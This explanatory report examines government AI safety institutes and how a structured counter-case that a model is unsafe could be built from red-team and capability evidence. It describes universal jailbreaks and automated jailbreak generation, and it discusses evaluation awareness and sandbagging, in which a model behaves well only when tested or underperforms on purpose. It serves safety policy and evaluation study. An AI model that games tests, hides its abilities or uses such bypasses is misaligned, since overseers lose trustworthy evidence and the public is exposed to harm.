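# Government AI safety institutes and the case that a model is unsafe

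## What is a case against an AI model, and which institutes could make one?

Since late 2023, several governments have set up small technical bodies to test the most advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and a centre inside the US Department of Commerce that has changed its name twice. Over the same years, the companies that build these models have begun to argue in writing that a new model is safe enough to release. The government institutes are obvious candidates to make the opposing case, that a model is unsafe, because they employ people who can test models and they don't sell models themselves.

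### Safety case and counter-case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. AI developers took this form of argument from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The usual definition comes from British military procurement. Under Defence Standard 00-56, whose current text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the argument and its evidence must together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given application and environment. The application and environment matter for AI because a model may be safe enough behind a company's monitored website but far from safe as a file that anyone can download.

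*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope is release to anyone with a free online account. The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of certain "red lines", and the evidence is a set of test reports. Nobody can measure such a small chance directly, so in practice the dispute would be over whether the red lines are in the right place and whether the model really falls short of them.

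The developer who wants to release the model usually writes the safety case. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer inside or outside the company then checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. In defence, the contractor likewise writes the case. This makes sense because the developer knows the system best, but the developer has also spent a great deal of money on the model and hopes it will be found safe. People who start from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to run the tests that could support it and stop looking once they have enough evidence, even when they are acting in good faith.

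As a partial remedy, the UK Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to use engineering methods that can find "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a specific safety claim, and to direct readers of their reports to any that exists. The Ministry can also bring in an independent auditor. Safety cases have still had critics for years, and Buhl and colleagues cite several who hold that they give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners think safety cases work.

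A counter-case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is *not* safe enough for the use and setting that a safety case covers. The AI Security Institute used the word in passing in a 2024 plan for research on safety cases. Its staff wanted published sketches to be specific enough that analyses and "countercases" could be concrete too.

A counter-case is more than a list of objections. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step of inference in a safety case. Suppose a developer reports that outside testers found no dangerous ability in a model, and it later emerges that the testers had only a weekend with it. This defeater badly weakens the safety case, but it doesn't show whether the model has the ability.

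How much a critic must show therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof. Safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues present them, start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so one good defeater can delay a release. Where a developer needs nobody's permission, it can release the model without answering the defeater, and anyone who wants to prevent that has to persuade somebody that the danger is real. Counter-cases therefore matter most where nobody is obliged to submit a safety case.

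### From a test result to a decision

Evidence for either kind of case comes largely from testing. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or biology. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and a very capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for instance by looking for wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The AI Security Institute counts a well-motivated red team's failure as evidence for a safety case, and by the same logic a red team's success is evidence for a counter-case.

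Pre-deployment testing means testing by outsiders before a model's public release. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way in 2026, according to a government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Its American counterpart had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the American testers versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Tests on these versions show what the model can do without its safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A counter-case against a model offered only through its maker's own service would need to show both.

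A test result can show how capable a model is without settling whether it is unsafe. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute reports on its website a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

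On its own, this comparison is a finding, meaning a single test result or observed fault that may serve as evidence but is not itself an argument about safety. It measures the relative ability of some models on some tasks and does not show whether anyone should have released GLM-5.2.

Suppose a critic wanted to argue that the Chinese company Z.ai should have kept the weights of its model GLM-5.2 private. (This is an illustration, not the institute's own argument.) The counter-case would need several steps, all of them necessary, and the institute's test bears only on the first, that GLM-5.2 matches closed models from around half a year earlier. The critic would next have to show that those older models could give a real attacker useful help, which requires evidence about attackers as well as test scores. The critic would also have to show that the older models' developers had blocked such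 help with filters and monitoring on their own servers, whereas people who download a model can run it without those safeguards and can train away its refusals. Finally, the critic would have to show that defenders had not used the intervening months to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit, and that the expected harm exceeds some stated limit.

Z.ai could use the same finding in a safety case. The company might argue that if equally capable closed models had been on sale for months, attackers gained little from the release and defenders had plenty of warning. The narrowing gap weakens that argument somewhat, since it leaves defenders less time. But the finding can support either side, and an institute that publishes only findings leaves readers to build whichever argument they prefer.

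A regulator's decision is separate from the counter-case. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard defines a regulator as an agency that ensures compliance with laws, regulations and established rules. Such an agency might forbid the release of GLM-5.2, allow it only as a monitored service, or let it go ahead. It would apply a threshold fixed in law and might have to weigh the model's benefits against the danger, so it could accept every step of the counter-case and still allow the release. It could also forbid the release without any counter-case, because the developer's own argument fell short. The ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) provides for this in defence projects that need outside approval. The project submits its evidence, and the approval or rejection is then kept in the file.

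### The institutes

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued for governments to do some of this testing in the British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It said that companies were doing most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. It wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It also said that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A private critic who wanted to argue that a model helps with biological weapons would lack that knowledge.

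The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. In November 2023 the government turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission, according to the founding paper, was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of the world from sudden progress in AI. Its functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

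In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said it would focus on serious AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. He also mentioned risks that come from the models themselves. A British counter-case would therefore probably concern misuse or loss of human control rather than bias. The institute's page about itself now gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That page and the footer of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still place it in the same department. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister,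 has recently played some part in its affairs too, and announced a new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American centre began in the same month, November 2023, when President Joe Biden's administration established the US AI Safety Institute under his executive order on AI. The administration housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute's original aims were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring interested parties together in a consortium.

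On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration's commerce secretary announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). It got its latest name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, press reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* were calling it CAISSI, which stands for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

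Other governments have followed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each have one, and Canada's is also abbreviated to CAISI. Unlike the others, the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has a law to enforce.

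### What their mandates allow

In the British institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that the institute "is not a regulator". Its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is not a test that a model passes or fails.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, draws a contrast with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, so one body finds the fault, announces it and can act on it. The British government gave its AI institute the job of finding faults and part of the job of announcing them, but not the job of acting on them.

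The founding paper rules out a verdict of "safe" but has no similar statement about "unsafe". This may be an oversight, but the paper's reason for caution applies much more strongly to a verdict of "safe". It warns that evaluations may not find the limits of a model's abilities or assure anyone that safeguards work. That is a good reason never to certify a model, because testers who fail to find a dangerous ability may have missed it. Testers who watch a model carry out a dangerous task don't have this problem, though they would still have to argue that the task could lead to harm. The department also hoped that evaluations would serve as an "early warning system", and it was working on ways for companies to act when governments identified potential risks. A counter-case would fit these aims fairly well.

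The American mandate is more specific and more restrictive. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. Its staff are to reach voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. They are to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems. The task closest to building a case against a model is the search for security vulnerabilities, back doors and covert malicious behaviour. It covers only adversaries' systems, so the mandate does not as plainly cover hidden faults in American models. Staff must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"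 of American technology by foreign governments.

No government appears to have formally given its institute the task of arguing that a model is unsafe, and the newest British instructions do not add it. At the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had the institute publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards, and he offered developers its help with independent evaluation of their models. Staff who wanted to set out why a particular model should stay unreleased would find some support in their mandate, at least in Britain. But they would have to make that decision themselves, and could not cite a duty if a developer or minister asked why.

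## How is such a case built, and what must its builder be able to see?

Staff who wrote a counter-case would have to borrow a method. Engineers in older industries have worked out most of one, largely because they had seen the harm bad safety cases can do. But they used similar terms for quite different things, and only some of them wanted anyone to argue against a safety case.

### Where the idea comes from

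On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, described the safety case's flaws to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The manufacturers had written the safety case without help from anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft, and it left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the fatal one. His *Nimrod Review* of 2009 called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that equipment was safe without asking what might make it unsafe. He recommended calling them "risk cases".

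Haddon-Cave wanted one short risk case for each type of aircraft, which the armed services or their regulator would write themselves. He did not propose a second, opposing document. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to as low a level as is reasonably practicable. It is still a safety case, though its title is better and its author is better informed. The Defence Secretary accepted much of the substance but refused the new name, saying it would add confusion. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a review of the military air regulator that the government set up after the inquiry, records this.

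Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, published a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her complaints is confirmation bias, or looking mainly for supporting evidence. The obvious remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* partly adopts this remedy by asking safety case writers to also study why the system may be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some of the standard criticisms as based on false premises but accept that the criticism about confirmation bias is credible.

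For AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that outside experts write a separate "risk case" against the developer's safety case. The two sides would exchange several rounds of argument, partly in person, and evaluators would then decide on the basis of both. They compared this to putting the AI system on trial. They based the process on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts vote and most of the discussion is on the public record. They also suggested that regulators pay for the work, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

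In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the original purpose. But the ministry rejected a change of name, which has no bearing on whether outsiders should write an opposing case. Clymer and his co-authors used Haddon-Cave's label for a new idea that needs its own defence, and they gave it only a few paragraphs.

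The closest ancestor, though less well known, is the "countercase" in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They define it as a structured case for the negation of the main claim, which is nearly what counter-case means here. In their scheme, however, the people building the safety case also write the countercase, to find holes in their own reasoning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise recommends it as a way of identifying sources of doubt. The passing mention by the AI Security Institute (AISI) fits this tradition. Its example was a red team attacking the controls around a model, where the safety case should specify whether the team can keep refining an attack. AISI did not propose writing countercases of its own.

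### From the developer's argument to the objection

An institute's staff must first specify which version of the model they are judging, with which safeguards, for which users, and against what limit on harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at the British institute, show why these details matter in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer claims only that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, and that any such harm would come through "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A tester who shows that a spy agency can defeat the safeguards hasn't contradicted the novice part of the argument. The developer also updates the safeguards every 24 hours, so a bypass that works on Monday may fail on Tuesday, and the counter-case needs to give a date as well as a version number.

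A critic is safest using the developer's own limit on harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that also depends on a model's benefits, so a critic who substitutes a stricter limit will end up arguing about values instead of evidence.

The critic then breaks the developer's argument into its parts. Goemans and colleagues, whose template concerns cyberattacks, distinguish claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. Some arguments divide a broad claim into narrower ones, which works only if together they cover the whole claim. Others use a test as a proxy for the real task. For example, a poor score on hacking puzzles can support the claim that a model can't find flaws in real software, but only if the puzzles are representative.

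Many developers publish test results without a full safety case. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a model is safe is implicitly arguing that it is too weak to do unacceptable harm. A critic can therefore often write out the missing argument, and a sensible critic would show it to the developer before attacking it.

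The 2025 example depends on a long chain of claims. The test requests must resemble what real misusers would ask. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones in use, and the red team must be more skilled than a typical novice. The model must behave in tests as it does with real users. The risk estimate must be conservative, and the developer must correct any problem within a month. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, although the assistant may still be safe for some other reason.

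Once the claims are laid out, the critic looks for defeaters. In the hacking puzzle example, a tester who gets the model to find a serious flaw in real software has contradicted the claim itself, which engineers call rebutting it. Other defeaters only undercut a claim, by removing the reason to believe it. The critic might discredit the evidence, for instance by showing that the developer gave the model one attempt at each puzzle when a real attacker would make hundreds. Or the critic might accept the scores but argue that they don't support the claim, because the puzzles are all about websites while the feared attacks are on power stations.

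Some undercutting defeaters can be found without testing. Feakins and colleagues found one by reading the template by Goemans and colleagues. The template supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. Undercutting defeaters alone don't make a counter-case, which also needs evidence of danger.

Before running a test, it is worth asking whether the result could tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, P(e | c), with its probability if the claim is false, P(e | not c). One measure they discuss is:

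(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A result near 1 means strong support, a result near 0 means almost worthless evidence, and a negative result counts against the claim. Suppose a chatbot refuses 500 plainly worded requests for help with weapons. This outcome is, say, 99% likely if its safeguards are good, but still perhaps 95% likely if a skilled attacker could get past them in an afternoon, because plain requests are the easiest to catch. The measure is therefore about 0.02. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend putting numbers on most evidence, and a rough judgment is usually enough.

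A critic can't simply reuse a developer's capability tests to argue that a model is unsafe. Developers build many of these tests to be easier than the real crime, so that failing them is reassuring. Goemans and colleagues deliberately pick the least demanding attacks, reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. But passing an easy test doesn't show that a model could carry out a real attack. One illustrative test that Clymer and colleagues gave in 2024 is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about developing biological weapons. A model that fails is probably no use to a terrorist, but one that passes may just know a lot of biology. The case that a model is unsafe therefore needs harder tests, closer to the actual harm.

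Finally, the critic should state what would answer the objection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses an imaginary claim, that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, to show how a developer can respond to a doubt about the evidence. The developer can refute the doubt, change the system to remove the problem, or accept that some doubt remains and argue that it is minor. If the doubt is serious and none of this works, the safety case has failed. Naming the required evidence in advance makes it much harder for the developer to respond with a vague assurance, and it stops the critic from inventing a new demand every time the developer meets the last one.

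### An invented example

The 2025 example safety case contains a formula for turning the results of red-team tests into an estimate of risk. Expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who has spent time *t*. Safeguards work by making attackers spend more of that time. If an attacker could get the needed answers from an unprotected model in 50 hours, and getting round the safeguards takes another 100, the attacker has to spend 150 hours for the same chance of success. The developer calculates R for the protected model, subtracts R for a world without the model, and compares the difference with the limit.

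This example and all its numbers are invented, and it uses single figures in place of the curves. A developer assumes that 1,000 people a year want to use its model for a certain kind of attack. Its red team reports that a bypass takes 100 hours, and its experts think 2% of them would spend that long. Each person who gets through has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. The expected number of serious events is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. The developer's stated limit is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, so it releases the model.

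An institute then puts five testers on the same version. Working separately, each finds a bypass in about 10 hours. The institute's experts estimate that 20% of would-be misusers would spend 10 hours. With the other figures unchanged, the estimate becomes 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.2 events a year (one every five years), which is four times the developer's own limit.

This is a fairly good counter-case, but the testers measured only the 10 hours. The 20% is a judgement, and the developer could challenge it by showing that fewer than 5% of would-be misusers would put in 10 hours, since 5% puts the estimate at exactly the limit of 0.05. That would be awkward, though not contradictory, for a company that has already said 2% would put in 100 hours. Smaller changes to the other figures could also combine to bring the estimate down. If there are really 500 would-be misusers and the chance of serious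 harm is 0.05%, the estimate falls to the limit even with the 20% unchanged.

A cleverer reply is that the extra attackers may be less dangerous. The institute assumed that someone who gives up after 10 hours is as dangerous as someone who would have persisted for 100. That seems unlikely, and in the formula from the 2025 example the chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps going. Suppose the 20 most determined people still have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, but the other 180 have a 0.01% chance. The total is then 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.038, which is back under the limit. The institute would need evidence about how casual attackers fare once they have the model's help, which a faster bypass doesn't provide.

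The developer could also argue that professional testers are much quicker than novices. In the 2025 example, the developer hires a red team more capable than the average novice so that the results err on the side of caution. This argument may hold if the bypass takes skill every time, because novices may well need 50 hours. But if the bypass is text that anyone can paste in front of a question, novices will need almost no time once somebody posts it online, and the institute's estimate is too low.

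The testers in the 2025 example keep working after the developer would have banned their accounts, so the developer adds time to their scores. An institute that tested from protected accounts would have to make the same correction.

Most likely, though, the developer would just fix the bypass. If that takes a month, the model runs at a yearly rate of 0.2 events for that month and 0.02 for the other eleven, which averages about 0.035. One such bypass a year keeps the developer under its limit, two put it exactly on the limit, and three put it over, at 0.065. To sustain the counter-case, the institute would have to show that new bypasses appear at least three times a year or that repairs take longer than a month. Testers can't establish this from one round of attacks, because it depends on the developer's conduct as much as on the model.

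So the institute could finish its counter-case by naming two things that would answer it. One is a repeat test in which the same five testers each spend, say, 100 hours on the repaired model and fail to get through, plus records showing that earlier repairs took less than a month. The other is good evidence that casual attackers are much less likely to cause serious harm.

### What a success or a failure can prove

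Critics have one advantage over developers. If a developer claims that no bypass exists, a single reproducible bypass refutes the claim, while no number of failed attacks could prove it. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues made a similar point about dangerous abilities, since a better prompt might reveal one that testers had missed.

Testers can use failed attacks to put an upper bound on the success rate. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.01, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. This isn't very reassuring for a popular chatbot, because a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes if people made a million attempts of the same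 kind. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 trials without a success.

The upper bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If the 300 attempts are really 10 ideas with 30 variations each, and the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only 10 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, rather than choosing methods at random from the testers' list, and together they can spend far more time searching.

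The advantage shrinks when the developer makes a more careful claim, as a sensible developer would. In the invented example, the developer claimed that a bypass takes about 100 hours. If that is true on average and a tester is equally likely to succeed in any given hour, a single tester has a 9.5% chance of getting through within 10 hours, and the chance that at least one tester in a team of ten does is 63%. An institute that announced one quick success and kept quiet about nine failures would therefore have published something close to what the developer predicted. By contrast, if the developer were right, the chance of five testers out of five succeeding within 10 hours would be less than one in 100,000.

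A counter-case about effort should therefore report how many testers tried, for how long, and how many failed. If people can copy a bypass, however, the fastest tester's time matters more than the average.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, puts this in doubt. A model might refuse dangerous requests only when it detects a test. It might also do badly on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

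More invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of a certain kind of situation, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then only 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without failing. If it did, the testers would report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, when in ordinary use it is 5%. Without evaluation awareness, the same model would have practically no chance of a clean result.

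In the 2025 example, the imaginary developer has to claim that behaviour in the evaluation is representative of behaviour in use, and it gives two main reasons. The first is that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that are served by helping novices cause large-scale harm. The second is that language models "do not appear capable" of faking good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The first reason is decent for this danger, but much weaker for the danger that a model escapes human control. The second was a judgement about the models of May 2025. A developer who wants to rely on it for a model released in 2026 has to show that it still holds for that model, and an institute can fairly ask for the evidence.

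One partial remedy is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples. Testing a model on dangerous tasks would be unsafe, so Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that testers carry out harmless stand-in tasks and train the model on their demonstrations. If the model still can't do the stand-ins, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. They warned that a sufficiently advanced model might resist even this training. AISI's template says that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, partly because sandbagging then matters more. A model that scores far below the threshold would be dangerous only if it were hiding a lot of its ability.

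Evaluation awareness mostly hurts the developer's side, because it undermines reassuring results. A model that gives real help with a cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Alarming results about a model's intentions are less secure, because a model that takes a scenario for a game may do things that it would never do with real people's money or lives. Testers who want to use such a result should reproduce it in a setting that the model has no reason to think is artificial.

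### What each kind of defeater requires

How much of this work an institute can do depends on what it can see. The following table lists the kinds of access, from what any customer has to documents that only the developer holds.

| What the critic wants to show | Kind of defeater | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass takes less effort than the developer claims | Contradicts a claim | Public use, ideally with permission to go on attacking when the developer would normally close the account |
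| The model has an ability that the developer says it lacks | Contradicts a claim | A version without safeguards, and the means to fine-tune it |
| Repairs take longer than the developer promised | Contradicts a claim | Incident logs with the dates of discovery and repair |
| The developer has overlooked a route to harm | Breaks an inference | The safety case itself |
| The released model or its safeguards differ from those in the tests | Breaks an inference | Both versions, or records that identify them |
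| The model behaves better in tests than in use | Breaks an inference | The model's written reasoning, training details and samples of real use |
| The developer trained the model on the test questions or on the red team's attacks | Discredits evidence | Training details |
| The red team had too little time, skill or reward | Discredits evidence | The full test reports behind the safety case |
| The developer underestimates the number or determination of attackers | Discredits evidence | The figures in the safety case, and outside knowledge of attackers |

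Anyone with an account can look for a way to bypass a model's safeguards. A bypass that works on the public product is hard to dismiss, because nobody can object that the wrong version was tested. But it doesn't show how much the model's answers would help an attacker. To find that out, testers need a version without safeguards, so that they can see everything the model can contribute. If they have only that version, though, they can't tell how well the safeguards work.

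A critic also needs to know how the model was trained. In the 2025 example, the developer promises not to train the model against the red team's attacks, apart from routine repairs. Otherwise the safeguards might learn to block those particular attacks and little else, and the next round of tests would make them look much more effective than they are. Nobody can check this promise by talking to the model. Feakins and colleagues also complain that people writing AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release and neglect earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data. A critic who sees only the finished model can't examine those choices either.

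The safety case itself may be the most useful document a developer can share, and sharing it takes no computing time. Without it, a critic has to guess which claims the developer is relying on and may spend months refuting one that the developer never needed. In the invented example, the institute could calculate that its result was four times the limit only because it knew the limit, the number of would-be misusers and the chance of harm per success. With public access alone, it could have reported only that five people got past the safeguards in 10 hours each. In most cases, the developer decides whether an institute gets more than public access.

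### The critic's own bias

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without favouring evidence that the system is safe. There is no reason to think it is any easier to write a counter-case without favouring evidence that the system is unsafe. Incentives can make the bias worse. In the 2025 example, the developer pays its red team large sums for getting past the safeguards, which is a good way to find holes but not to get a balanced account of how common they are.

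Biased critics can also easily choose the most alarming plausible value for every input. In the invented example, doubling both the number of would-be misusers and the chance of harm turns 0.2 events a year into 0.8, and neither change would look outrageous on its own. Almost any capable model would fail such an assessment. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly worry that excessive caution leads people to reject good systems.

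One response is to stop arguing for conclusions fixed in advance. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An institute could likewise publish its measurements without a verdict, which would reduce the temptation to exaggerate. But the developer will usually have argued publicly that its model is safe, and a list of measurements would leave that argument unanswered.

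It seems better to accept that both documents will be one-sided and to make the bias easy to catch. An institute can report its failed attacks along with its successful ones. It can give its best estimate of each input next to the cautious one, and show whether the conclusion holds with both. It can also have someone on its staff argue the developer's side before publication, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that a safety case's authors argue against their own case. In the invented example, that person would probably have noticed that casual attackers are less dangerous before the developer pointed it out.

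The trial that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 also depends on having a judge. Two biased advocates can produce a good decision if both have seen the same evidence and someone competent hears them both. If the developer has published a detailed safety case and a regulator will read the institute's reply, the institute can reasonably concentrate on the case that the model is unsafe. If neither is true, readers may see only the institute's side, so the institute should also present the strongest argument that the model is safe.

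## Has the British institute argued that any model is unsafe?

The British institute does not appear to have published a full counter-case against any model. It has published worrying test results for several named models, and in November 2026 its directors warned the Prime Minister that AI in general might advance beyond human control. But it has not said publicly that a developer should have withheld a particular model.

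### Two years of tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the broadest account of the institute's testing. Staff had tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, and the results cover language models released up to October 2025. They usually ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best score any model had reached by a given date.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which are meant for someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best models completed about half, and in 2025 one model completed some tasks that usually take ten years' experience. Models still could not complete most longer attacks. In a simulated network that an attacker has to get through in stages, they were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other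 two.

Some of the biology results come closer to what a counter-case needs, because they measure how much a model helps people. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recreating a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for those who used a leading model than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds differ from probability. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 34% of the model group succeeded, a rate 3.4 times as high.

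Someone with a feasible plan would also still have to make the virus. AISI checked a selection of plans in a real laboratory, and it says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. A critic could use this as evidence that models remove some of the obstacles to a biological attack, but would still need to show that the remaining obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection, wouldn't stop most attackers.

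In the institute's best-known result, its red team found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a way past a system's safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The institute compared how much work it took to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. One took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and warns that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

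The seven-hour figure may already be out of date as a measure of protection. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the production of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone with such a tool could need much less expert time.

These results are good defeaters for any safety case that depends on safeguards being unbreakable. They are much weaker against the more careful claim that a bypass takes a certain amount of effort. To use them against that claim, a reader would need to know which system took 10 minutes and what its developer had promised, but the institute identifies the two systems only as Model A and Model B. AISI says it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and that nobody should read the results as a forecast.

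DSIT said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the Trends Report was not meant to make policy recommendations. The department also said the report would be published regularly, but the institute's blog had listed no second edition by late October 2026.

### Models that the institute has named

The institute does name models when it publishes individual evaluations. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

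The British institute found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, a kind of test that most models had failed a few months earlier. One of the institute's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. By May, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

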